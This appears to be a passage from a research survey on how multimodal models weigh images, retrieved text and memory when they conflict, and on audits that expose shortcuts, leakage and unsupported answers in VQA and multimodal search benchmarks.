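The proposed explanation is that the model matches a photograph to the question too late to suppress its recall of stored facts. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the input, for example from the words of the document to the name in the question. A smaller network, called an MLP, then processes each position separately, and earlier studies link the MLPs in the early and middle layers to the recall of stored facts. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, attention can match the name to a text document early enough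 to suppress this recall. A photograph must pass through more layers before the network can match it to the name.

The researchers tested this in three steps, using one smaller model from each family:

1. They switched off the MLPs at the subject's position, five layers at a time. Answers about pictured subjects moved towards the document, while those about named subjects changed much less. The MLPs were therefore promoting the remembered answer mainly when the subject was pictured.
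2. They blocked attention from the subject to the document. Answers about named subjects moved strongly towards memory, and restoring the MLPs' original outputs reversed most of this. Attention to the document had therefore been suppressing recall through the MLPs.
3. They took the picture's representation from a late layer, in a run without the false document, and inserted it into the first layer. The rate of remembered answers fell close to the rate for named subjects.

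The third step is the most direct evidence for the timing explanation because it gives the network an already processed picture at the start. By contrast, asking the models to reason before answering left gaps of 16 to 31 points. The models gave fewer remembered answers about pictured subjects when the name in the document was replaced with the same photograph as in the question, but a different photograph of the same subject worked less well. That is a problem for retrieval, since a search will usually return a different photograph from the one the user took.

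### When the evidence disagrees with itself

Retrieved documents can also contradict each other. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, tests this with CMC-Bench, which has 3,768 items from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. The conflicts involve facts, time, entities or level of detail, and four open models answered under four conditions:

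| Condition | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Supports the marked answer | Supports the marked answer |
| Image correct | Contradicts it | Supports it |
| Text correct | Supports it | Is wrong or comes from another item |
| Both wrong | Does not support it | Does not support it |

Accuracy was 17 to 46 points lower when the evidence conflicted than when it was aligned. Catapang concludes that the models often favour one form of evidence instead of identifying the correct source. Showing this requires the two middle conditions, because a model that always follows the text would do well when the text is correct and fail when only the image is.

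Accuracy is a harsh measure here, though. Suppose a chart shows sales of 40 and the passage gives 50. If nothing in the input reveals which is right, a model that reports the disagreement behaves better than one that happens to pick the marked answer. Catapang also separates declining to answer from inventing an answer that neither source supports, a difference that a single "hallucination" score would hide. Qwen3-VL-4B declined on 31.7 percent of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B invented answers on 51.9 percent.

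*KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025), also known as SegSub, takes WebQA questions that come with two pictures and alters one picture so that the two conflict and the only correct response is to decline to answer. For example, a question asks the colour of a room's ceiling, but the ceiling is a different colour in each photograph. The tested models acknowledged the conflict less than 1 percent of the time. They usually gave one of the two colours, choosing each about equally often.

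Two human raters found the "cannot answer" label right for 82 percent of a sample of these items, so faulty items can't explain such a low score. The scoring may still have missed some good responses, because it relied on phrases about missing information or an inability to decide, and a model that just listed both colours might not have used any.

Fine-tuning taught the models to decline to answer, but they also declined on many unaltered pairs of pictures that contained the answer. A test of this kind therefore needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always declining.

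Carragher and colleagues also removed the object that a question was about. No untuned model recognised the problem more than 30 percent of the time. ChatGPT correctly reported that a child in a field was holding nothing, but it said a baseball player in a stadium was holding a bat that the researchers had erased. The surroundings probably made the bat seem likely.

When Carragher and colleagues changed an object's colour or shape instead, models gave the original answer only about 20 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models are largely robust to conflicts between pictures and internal knowledge, but two problems weaken this result. The raters judged the new label wrong for 24 percent of these items, so some original answers may have been correct because the edit had failed. Models may also never have known many of the details, such as the colour of the horse that one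 athlete rode at the 2008 Olympics.

### The wolf, the moon and the sun

In all of these tests, researchers infer a model's use of evidence from its answers. If the model is openly available, they can also measure what happens between the input and the answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, using pictures of implausible scenes. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the", which gives no hint of anything unusual.

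Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent and Gemma3-12B gave it about 100 percent. With the picture, the probability of "moon" fell to 17 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.02 percent for Gemma3-12B, while "sun" reached 26 and 44 percent, respectively.

Ortu and colleagues repeated this with more than 430 pictures per model, comparing one word that fits common knowledge with one that fits the picture. They kept items where the common-knowledge word was more probable without the picture. With the picture, that word was still more probable on only 27 percent of the items for LLaVA-NeXT and 24 percent for Gemma 3. The method slightly favours the picture, because the researchers chose the common-knowledge word by its probability without the picture and the other word by its probability with it. Even so, the drop from nearly all items to about a quarter is large.

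Ortu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that determine which of the two words the model produces. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different parts of the input. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 heads in total and Gemma 3 has 768. The researchers used the logit lens, which translates a head's output directly into scores for words, as if it were the output of the whole network. If "moon" gets a higher score than "sun", the head favours common knowledge on that item.

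Most attention heads did not strongly favour either common knowledge or the picture. Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured each one. Both groups were mainly in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads directed 61 percent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 percent for the knowledge heads and 22 percent for an average head.

### Changing a head instead of watching it

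An attention map shows where a head gets its information, but not whether the answer depends on that information. A later layer may discard it, or other heads may supply it too. Changing the head and rerunning the same input tests this directly, just as altering one retrieved document tests whether an answer depends on that document.

Ortu and colleagues weakened the picture heads' attention to the image and strengthened the knowledge heads' attention to the text. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share of items on which the common-knowledge word was ahead rose from 27 to 74 percent. The opposite change lowered it to 16 percent. For Gemma 3, which started at 18 percent in this test, the first change raised the share to as high as 83 percent.

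Several controls support the result:

- The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.
- Removing the picture heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on a separate test of whether an object is present. Removing the whole image reduced accuracy on that test to chance, so these heads aren't simply the ones that let the model see.
- Blanking the 10 to 30 percent of the image that the picture heads attended to most made LLaVA-NeXT favour common knowledge much more often. Blanking random areas made little difference.
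- On a second set of pictures, with objects in unusual colours, the same method selected 13 of the same 20 picture heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the same 20 in Gemma 3.

But some of the changes were stronger than anything the network does by itself. Attention weights are never negative, but at the strongest setting the formula multiplies the image weights by −2, which subtracts the picture's information instead of removing it. At that setting, the common-knowledge word's average rank in LLaVA-NeXT's list of possible next words also fell from 3rd to 31st. "Moon" can rank above "sun" in this comparison even if the model would output neither. The experiment therefore shows that these heads influence the balance between the two words, but not that adjusting them produces a good answer.

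In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) locate such heads using values that the network itself produces. They run a question with only a picture, with only a text, and with a picture and text that disagree. They then copy one head's output from the picture-only run into the conflicting run and measure how the answer shifts, and do the same with the text-only run. A head scores highly only if the first copy moves the answer towards the picture and the second moves it towards the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ten examples were enough to find a pattern of heads that stayed stable with larger samples.

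### From open models to closed ones

Internal tests like these require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can run them only on open models, and they usually choose small ones to save computing time. The details may well differ in other models. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model suppressed recall for both named and pictured subjects, while the 12-billion-parameter one did so mainly for named subjects. Larger Qwen and Ministral models still had a gap between named and pictured subjects, so size isn't the only cause. Ortu and colleagues also studied only models that process the image in a separate encoder before passing it to the language model, and other designs may combine images and text differently.

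In the test with two passages, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image in both orders, while most open models changed which passage they followed depending on the order. This difference could easily come from a different internal mechanism. Outside researchers can still run the behavioural tests on a closed model, such as naming a building in one run and showing it in another. If the answers differ, the closed model shows the same effect, but the cause could be different.

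### Do pictures override memory?

Ortu and colleagues' results may seem to contradict those of MMKC-Bench because the pictures conflicted with the model's memory in one study and agreed with it in the other. In MMKC-Bench, models kept their original answers more often than they adopted the planted ones. Jia and colleagues had falsified only the text, so a document that called the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower contradicted both the model's memory and the genuine pictures. In the wolf example, the picture contradicts the model's memory and the text supports neither. A model that always followed the picture would keep its original answer in the first case and change it in the second.

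That can't be the full explanation, because models don't always follow the picture. The models in WhatIfVis often gave the usual answer even when told to rely on an altered image. In Pan and colleagues' tests, which pair a picture with a text that contradicts it, three of the four open models followed the text more often than the picture. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed the picture on 47 percent of the items and the text on 42 percent. When the researchers heavily blurred the pictures, it followed the picture on only 3 percent, although it could still answer 65 percent of the questions from the blurred picture alone. The clarity of each source evidently matters as well as its form.

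*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* offers another explanation. In its tests, models relied more on memory when a query image identified the subject, as it does in MMKC-Bench. This could matter even for facts the image may not show, such as a person's occupation.

To settle the question, a tester would need to vary the picture and the text separately on the same items. Unusual colours would work well, because either a picture or a sentence can state them. Suppose a model knows that strawberries are red, and the question is what colour the strawberry is:

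| Picture | Document | Evidence for "red" | Evidence for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | States that it is blue | Memory | Document |
| Blue strawberry | Does not mention colour | Memory | Picture |
| Red strawberry | States that it is blue | Memory and picture | Document |
| Blue strawberry | States that it is red | Memory and document | Picture |

If models generally rely on memory, "red" should be the usual answer in the first two rows as well as the third. If the genuine pictures explain MMKC-Bench's result, "red" should be much more common in the third row than in the first. Comparing the first two rows would show whether a picture or a document overrides memory more often.

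The question should name the strawberry every time, to keep the form of the subject constant. A second version could show the strawberry in a grey photograph instead of naming it, to measure the effect of changing the form separately. The tester should also reverse the order of the picture and the document, and check that the model reports the colour correctly when given each one alone and asked what it shows.

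## Audits for questions answerable without the intended evidence

The tests described so far change what a model receives. Audits instead look for flaws in the questions themselves.

For *VQA*, an early visual question answering benchmark, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images, but models learned to answer many of them from the wording alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was right for 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent, because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and mostly asked about things in it. To reduce this problem, Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, which pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question. A model that ignores the images gives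 the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. The accuracy of a model that received only the question fell from 48.21 percent on the old set to 41.40 percent on the new one. It could still be right about one image in each pair, and workers found no suitable second image for 22 percent of the questions.

### Five search benchmarks, with and without search

Benchmarks with a search step can have further shortcuts. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, 2026) audited five datasets for testing multimodal search. SimpleVQA has short factual questions about pictures, LiveVQA has questions about recent news images and videos, and FVQA has questions about facts that a picture doesn't show. BrowseComp-VL requires several steps of searching. MMSearch has 300 questions, 171 of which include an image (*VSearcher*, 2026).

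Zeng and colleagues first gave models the query image and the question, and compared their results with no search, image search using the whole query image, text search, and both searches together. They then replaced the image with a caption written by a large Qwen model and repeated the runs without search and with text search. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracies in percent. The last column is VDR-Bench, the researchers' own replacement benchmark.

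| Input and search | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL | MMSearch | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no search | 69.7 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 43.1 | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| Image, image search | 75.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 50.3 | 9.8 |
| Image, text search | 67.3 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| Image, both searches | 74.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 52.9 | 69.6 | 10.6 |
| Caption, no search | 54.0 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 4.6 |
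| Caption, text search | 54.7 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 5.2 |

Gemini answered 69.7 percent of the questions in SimpleVQA with no search, and both searches together added only five points. This makes SimpleVQA a poor test of search, but it isn't a design flaw. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it to measure models' factual accuracy, so they wanted questions that a model could answer from its own knowledge.

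*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) describes LiveVQA, a benchmark whose designers collected material from April 2024 to early May 2025 so that it would be newer than the models' training data. Gemini still answered 60.3 percent of the questions without search. Some questions test only basic recognition, such as identifying where a picture was taken, which may not require knowledge of the news.

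Text search raised Gemini's LiveVQA score to 72.7 percent, compared with 64.3 percent for image search. Zeng and colleagues treat results like this as a sign that the text reveals the answers, but Gemini still had the query image during text search, so it could have recognised the subject and searched for its name. Replacing the image with a caption is a better test. This lowered the text-search score to 56.0 percent, so the image itself mattered for many questions.

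A caption describes the picture, and the model that wrote it may have recognised a landmark and named it, so the caption runs don't show that a question needs no picture. Gemini's 54.0 percent on SimpleVQA shows how often a description can stand in for the image. To find out how often the question's wording is enough, Zeng and colleagues would have needed a run with the question alone, like the one Goyal and colleagues used.

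The size of the loss also depends on the model. Without search, Gemini lost between 5.0 and 23.4 points on the five older sets when a caption replaced the image. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the change ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.7. A larger model from the same family wrote the captions, so they may have contained nearly everything Qwen3-VL-30B could recognize in the images.

Newer models score higher on these sets. In *AdaVDR* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 86.1 percent on MMSearch with search tools, compared with 55.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That rise could come from better searching or from greater internal knowledge, and telling which would require no-search scores for both models under the same conditions.

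### Leaks in the text and matches for the picture

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of text search's success to cross-textual leakage, where several facts in a question together identify the subject. Suppose a question shows a photograph of the glass pyramid at the Louvre and asks where its architect, a Pritzker Prize winner born in Guangzhou, went to university. Many people were born in Guangzhou and dozens of architects have won the prize, but only I. M. Pei fits both descriptions, so a text search can find him without the photograph.

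A filter that discards questions a model can answer from memory won't catch questions answerable from text alone, because the model may need a search to combine the facts. *MERRIN* (2026) uses a stricter check. Annotators split each question into smaller ones and try to answer each by text search. They then search again with the known answer included, looking for text that reveals it. They keep the question only if, for at least one part, neither search finds text that gives the answer.

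If a benchmark's query image came from the web, searching with the whole image may return the same photograph along with its title. The model then has the subject's name after one search, without having to work out which part of the picture matters. This shortcut isn't available for a new photo that a user takes of their own dog, because there is no titled copy online to find.

Whole-image search raised Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 19.0 points on FVQA and 17.6 points on MMSearch, which fits this explanation. But image search could also have helped as intended, by finding different photographs of the same thing. A tester could separate the two effects by removing near-duplicates from the search results and rerunning the questions.

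### VDR-Bench

Zeng and colleagues designed VDR-Bench to block both shortcuts. They started with pictures and wrote the questions afterwards:

1. A model picked out detailed images that contained several objects.
2. Annotators cropped single objects, such as a logo or a person, and ran an image search on each crop.
3. A model and then human checkers confirmed what each crop showed. The checkers also made sure that searching with the whole image wouldn't easily reveal the name.
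4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simple question about each object, and people reviewed it.
5. The researchers made the questions harder by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. A question about a logo could become one about the city where the company has its headquarters.
6. An automatic check confirmed that the recorded searches and the graph led to the answer. People then removed questions that a model could answer from text or general knowledge alone.

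The result is 2,000 questions in ten subject areas. Gemini scored 8.2 percent without search, which suggests that few of the questions can be answered that way. But using both searches together raised its score only to 10.6 percent, and text search alone lowered it to 5.4 percent. Gemini's scores are all consistent with a sample of 500 questions. If that was the sample size, the gain from both searches is just 12 questions and could be due to chance.

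A low score without search is not enough to show that a benchmark tests the use of evidence, because obscure or wrongly marked questions also get low scores, with or without search. Researchers can rule this out by giving the model gold evidence, meaning just the facts and images relevant to each question. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) ran this test on 634 questions about long conversations that include images. GPT-5.4 answered 93.13 percent correctly with this evidence, and 1.74 percent with the images removed.

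VDR-Bench has no matching gold-evidence result, but better searching shows that many of its questions are answerable. Zeng and colleagues let models search with cropped parts of the image instead of the whole image, then added instructions to keep cropping, searching and checking over several rounds. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No search | Cropped-image and text search | With repeated cropping |
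|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 19.2 | 26.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.6 | 13.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 17.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.8 | 21.2 | 27.4 |

Gemini's score rose from 10.6 percent with whole-image and text search to 30.0 percent with repeated cropping, so its search method was a large part of the problem. Vision-DeepResearch-30B, which was trained for this kind of search, went from 4.8 to 37.8 percent on a smaller test set even without the extra instructions.

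Zeng and colleagues suggest that models with strong internal knowledge are prone to "lazy search", answering from that knowledge instead of using the tools. This would explain why Gemini gained so much from being told to continue. But the instructions also gave it a better way to search, and the scores can't separate the two effects.

VDR-Bench also measures entity recall, which is whether a system found the people, places and things that lead to the answer. Unlike evidence recall, it gives no partial credit for a question. A judge model compares the entities named in the search record with a gold list, and gives the question 1 if the record covers the list well enough and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all questions.

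On the smaller test set, Gemini answered 18.8 percent of the questions correctly with cropped-image and text search, but its entity recall was only 13.0 percent. If both figures come from the same run, it answered at least 5.8 percent of the questions correctly without finding the intended entity, which is nearly a third of its correct answers. It may have known those answers, guessed them or reached them another way, or the judge may have been too strict. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-VL-30B show the same pattern. Accuracy can therefore overstate how often the search succeeded, even on a benchmark with few leaks.

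Strict marking can also make a benchmark look more resistant to internal knowledge than it is. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 204 search tasks, counting an answer as correct only if it contained every required item and nothing else. No model scored above 6.37 percent without tools, and the best system with search reached 26.47 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 6.37 percent without tools but got an average of 22.61 percent of the intermediate results right, so it could evidently answer a good deal more from internal knowledge or guessing than its accuracy suggests.

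VisSearch-Bench also compares levels of access to retrieved images. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 12.25 percent with text search only, 19.12 percent when it could also search for images but received only descriptions of them, and 22.55 percent when it could inspect the images. Compared with when it could inspect the images, the model lost 26 correct answers and gained 5 with text search only, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With descriptions, it lost 20 and gained 13, which could easily be due to chance. Visual information clearly helps on these tasks, but the evidence that this model needed to see the images itself is much weaker.

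### When the picture gives away the document

A shortcut can also affect the retriever. In *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025), Lee, Jung and colleagues examined datasets such as InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, where the query image shows the subject of the target document. If the image shows Michigan Central Station, the target is the article about the station, whatever the question is. A retriever can find the article by matching the query image to the article's picture, without using the question.

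To test whether retrieval depended on the question, Lee and colleagues trained an existing retriever, MuKA, on the query images alone. On Encyclopedic-VQA, it kept nearly 90 percent of the recall it had with both images and questions. It is reasonable to look for facts about a subject in the article about it, but a high score on such a dataset provides little evidence that the retriever can use the question. Adding distractor objects to the query images would make the subject harder to pick out, but the subject would still identify the article.

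Their alternative, RETINA, uses a picture of something that the target document mentions. One example shows a photograph of Scammonden Reservoir and asks which cycling path crosses the dam of "this reservoir". The answer is in the article about the Pennine Cycleway, so finding the article about the reservoir isn't enough.

A language model generated the questions, and the researchers discarded a question if a keyword search returned its article in the top five results. People then reviewed about 6,800 of the remaining questions and accepted 29.16 percent, for a test set of 2,000. About three-quarters of the rejected questions had more than one right answer, and 21 percent could be answered without the image.

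The table shows Recall@5, the percentage of questions for which the marked article was among the top five results. Lee and colleagues trained all three retrievers, including their own, MIMIR, on both Encyclopedic-VQA and RETINA.

| Retriever | Pictures stored with each article | InfoSeek | Encyclopedic-VQA | RETINA, articles seen in training | RETINA, new articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFLMR | None | 40.7 | 63.9 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
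| MuKA | Its subject | 51.7 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| MIMIR | Its subject and related things | 53.3 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

MuKA's recall was 64.9 percent on Encyclopedic-VQA but 8.6 percent on RETINA's new articles. The missing shortcut explains at most part of the difference, because PreFLMR, which stores no pictures with the articles, also did badly. Finding the articles that answer RETINA's questions is harder in general. MuKA's errors are better evidence that it relied on the shortcut, because its top result was more often the article about the thing in the photograph than the article with the answer.

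MIMIR stores pictures of related things with each article, so a photograph of a reservoir can match an article about a cycle route. More pictures alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers gave MuKA the same number of extra images, made by cropping and flipping the main image, its recall on new articles fell from 8.6 to 6.3 percent.

However, MIMIR works by making it possible to match the query image again. When Lee and colleagues removed the question, recall on RETINA fell by nearly half, so the image alone was still enough for about half of the successful searches. RETINA also doesn't control for what the answering model already knows. GPT-4o scored 37.5 percent on the questions about new articles with no retrieved documents, and 57.2 percent with MIMIR's results.

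### Filtering out questions that a model answers unaided

A common way to clean a benchmark is to ask a model every question without the evidence and discard the ones it gets right. The 2024 paper *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* drew attention to the need for cleaning by reporting that many questions in popular benchmarks didn't require the image and that some had leaked into training data. But this kind of filter discards some questions that require the evidence and keeps some that don't.

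Luck is the simplest cause. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 such questions, and a model knows the answers to 200 and guesses the rest. It gets about 400 right, so the filter discards 200 questions that the model knew and 200 good ones that it guessed. A tester can estimate the share it knew from its score and the number of options, n:

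share known = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here that is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20 percent. The formula gives the number of leaks but not which questions they are.

Testing with more models catches more questions that can be answered without the evidence, but it also produces more lucky guesses. Suppose three models know the answers to the same 200 of 1,000 four-option questions and guess independently on the rest. Discarding every question that any of them got right would leave only about 338 of the 800 questions that do need the evidence. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, used this rule with three leading models and removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks. They acknowledge that scores on the remaining questions are useful only for comparing those three models.

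The questions that remain after filtering can also be unfairly hard. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent after filtering, below the score of about 20 percent expected from random guessing. The filter had kept only the questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so the model was wrong again whenever adding the image didn't change its answer.

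Repeating each question reduces the effect of lucky guesses. *CaptionQA* (2025) runs its filter ten times per question and shuffles the options each time. *MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each question, with the correct answer in a different position in each. Suppose a test has 800 four-option questions that do require the evidence. A filter that discarded every question a model got right once would remove about 200 of them through random guessing, while one that required correct answers in all four versions would remove about 3. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected eight answers per question from each of five models and discarded questions with an average accuracy above 50 percent, or 80 percent for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7 percent of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks.

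Repetition doesn't help when a model always makes the same guess. If it assumes that flowers are yellow, it will be right about every yellow flower, and the filter will discard those questions even though the picture is the only good evidence for the answer. The filtered set then contains mostly flowers of other colours, and a model could score better by avoiding the obvious answer. VQA v2 avoids this problem by keeping the question and adding a second image that shows a flower of another colour.

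The wording of the filter's prompt can also affect which questions it catches. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A filter that tells the model the image is missing may therefore miss questions that the model can answer without the image in an ordinary test.

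Different models can also answer different queries without the intended evidence. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the query is a picture plus a requested change, such as "Show three bottles of soft drink". On one dataset, CIRR, the best single retriever found the target from the picture or the text alone for 64.4 percent of the queries. At least one of the 11 retrievers did so for 83.6 percent. Luck probably explains little of this, because the target had to rank in the top ten of 21,552 images.

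Filtering also raises the proportion of bad questions, because no model can reliably answer a question that has no clear answer. People checked 4,741 of the queries that survived Attimonelli and colleagues' filter across four datasets and judged only 35.6 percent well formed. The most common fault was that many images fit the query equally well.

Testing existing models without images, even a large group of them, may miss patterns that a model could learn through training. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The questions and options evidently contained cues to the answers.

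Finally, a filter goes out of date as models learn more. *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that many MMSearch questions were chosen because leading models struggled with them without search. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working unaided, answered 39.8 percent of the questions that include images. MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, was also filtered to remove those that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 858 of the 1,730 right without the images. With four options per question, the formula above suggests that the model could answer about a third without guessing.

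Questions about events after a model's training avoid this problem only until the next model is trained. A more durable approach is to keep all the questions and repeat the no-evidence run for every new model, several times and with the answer options shuffled. If the tester publishes each model's answers with and without evidence, readers can set aside the questions that a particular model could already answer without the evidence.

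## Audits for answers the evidence does not support

A benchmark that requires evidence can still score its use wrongly. If the reference answer is missing from the documents or contradicts them, a model loses marks for reading them correctly. A model can also lose marks for a good answer if a vague question has several and the benchmark accepts only one. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) found both faults in text-only benchmarks in a review of 800 questions that annotators had labelled unanswerable.

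Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) for these faults. In both benchmarks, the model sees a photograph of something, such as a church, and must give a fact that the photograph doesn't reveal, such as who designed it. The evidence is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Where the marked answers came from

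Chen, Hu and colleagues generated nearly all of InfoSeek's 1.3 million questions from Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers edit separately from Wikipedia (*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, 2023). Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Dominus Flevit Church", "designer" and "Antonio Barluzzi". Annotators wrote question templates for 300 relations, and a program combined these with photographs of the subjects to produce questions like "Who designed this building?"

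The answers therefore come from Wikidata, while the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which may give a different value or none. To avoid such mismatches, Chen and colleagues kept a question only if a program could find its answer in the subject's Wikipedia article. They checked 200 of the remaining questions by hand and found the answer in the article for 97 percent of them.

An article can contain the words of an answer without supporting that answer. One question asks in which year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened, and the answer marked correct is 1916. The article mentions 1916, but as the year construction ended.

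The article collection has also changed. Chen and colleagues did not release theirs, so *EchoSight* (Yan and Xie, 2024) replaced it with 100,000 articles selected from E-VQA's collection. Later studies, including the audit, use this replacement. Some answers may be missing only because the replacement contains different versions of the articles.

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) avoided the mismatch by taking both questions and answers from Wikipedia. For some questions, annotators filled in templates such as "Who founded this monastery?" from the subject's article and marked the section with the answer. For most of the others, a model generated a question and answer from one section, and annotators checked that the section supported the answer. Mensink and colleagues usually recorded a single answer, which they considered unambiguous given the articles.

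### Missing answers and vague questions

In the audit's first pass, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to check whether each subject's article supported the marked answer. About 22 percent of InfoSeek's answers and 1 percent of E-VQA's had no support, a difference consistent with how the two benchmarks were made.

One InfoSeek question asks for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The answer marked correct is "10 foot", but the supplied article doesn't give an elevation. The benchmark therefore gives full marks to a model that remembers the figure from training and none to a model that reports that the article lacks it. The question fails what Ma and colleagues call answer derivability, the requirement that the answer marked correct follow from the supplied evidence.

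Other articles contradict the marked answer. InfoSeek gives the weight of a McLaren car as 1,302 kilograms, and the article gives 1,301. For another question, InfoSeek's answer is a range of 112 to 158 days, and the article gives 131. The audit counts both as faults, but InfoSeek's original scoring would accept the article's figure in both cases, because it allows any number within 10 percent of a marked value or inside a marked range.

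The audit also labelled 47 percent of InfoSeek's questions and 59 percent of E-VQA's as ambiguous, because they leave out a detail needed to settle on one answer:

| Missing detail | Example | InfoSeek (%) | E-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property | "How big can this plant become?" (height or diameter) | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Which place or level of detail | "In which country or region does this animal live?" | 30.3 | 27.5 |
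| Which period or unit of time | "When is the mating period of this bird?" | 2 | 10 |

The reference answer to one E-VQA question about a mating period is "Spring". The article supports this, but its next sentence points to late April to June. A model that answers with those months has used the evidence well but may still be marked wrong. Text-only benchmarks have similar problems. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was marked wrong for saying the Washington Square Arch is made of "marble" instead of "Tuckahoe marble".

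### Repairing the questions

Ma and colleagues then repaired both benchmarks in four steps:

1. Two language models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, checked InfoSeek's answers against the articles. An answer counted as unsupported only if both models agreed, and the researchers removed those questions. For E-VQA, they checked the section that annotators had already marked.
2. Where the evidence gave a different answer, DeepSeek replaced the marked answer with the one in the evidence. If the evidence gave no usable answer, the question was dropped.
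3. Ambiguous questions received the smallest edit that would leave one answer. The mating question became "Which season during the year is the mating period?"
4. A final check confirmed that the new question didn't give away its answer, that the evidence still supported the answer, and that no other answer fitted.

This removed 18.3 percent of the 71,335 InfoSeek questions and none of the 4,750 from E-VQA. For their experiments, Ma and colleagues used 1,924 of the remaining InfoSeek questions, keeping only one photograph for each combination of subject and wording. The repair had changed the wording of 76.1 percent of these questions and the answers to 38.8 percent. In E-VQA, it changed 48.5 percent of the questions and 2.9 percent of the answers.

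Two annotators then answered a sample of the repaired questions using only the gold evidence. Their answers matched the marked answer on 91.5 percent of 200 InfoSeek questions and 92.9 percent of 475 E-VQA questions. Most repaired questions are therefore answerable from the evidence, but it is hard to tell how much the repair helped without the same check on the original questions. The repair also missed some faults, including one in the question about the Nuremberg courthouse, which an annotator caught.

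### How the rankings changed

Ma and colleagues ran the same systems on the original and repaired versions of the same questions, with the same weights and photographs. Four of the systems choose their evidence in different ways:

- IBA shows a multimodal model the names of 20 candidate subjects and has it pick the likeliest. A standard text reranker then selects one section from their articles. IBA needs no extra training.
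- EchoSight also selects one section, but with a reranker trained on both images and text.
- ReflectiVA uses a model trained to judge which sections are relevant, and answers from all of those.
- Wiki-PRF uses a model trained to search several times with different tools and filter the results.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Qwen2.5-VL is a plain multimodal model, apparently run without retrieved documents.

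| System | InfoSeek, original | InfoSeek, repaired | E-VQA, original | E-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
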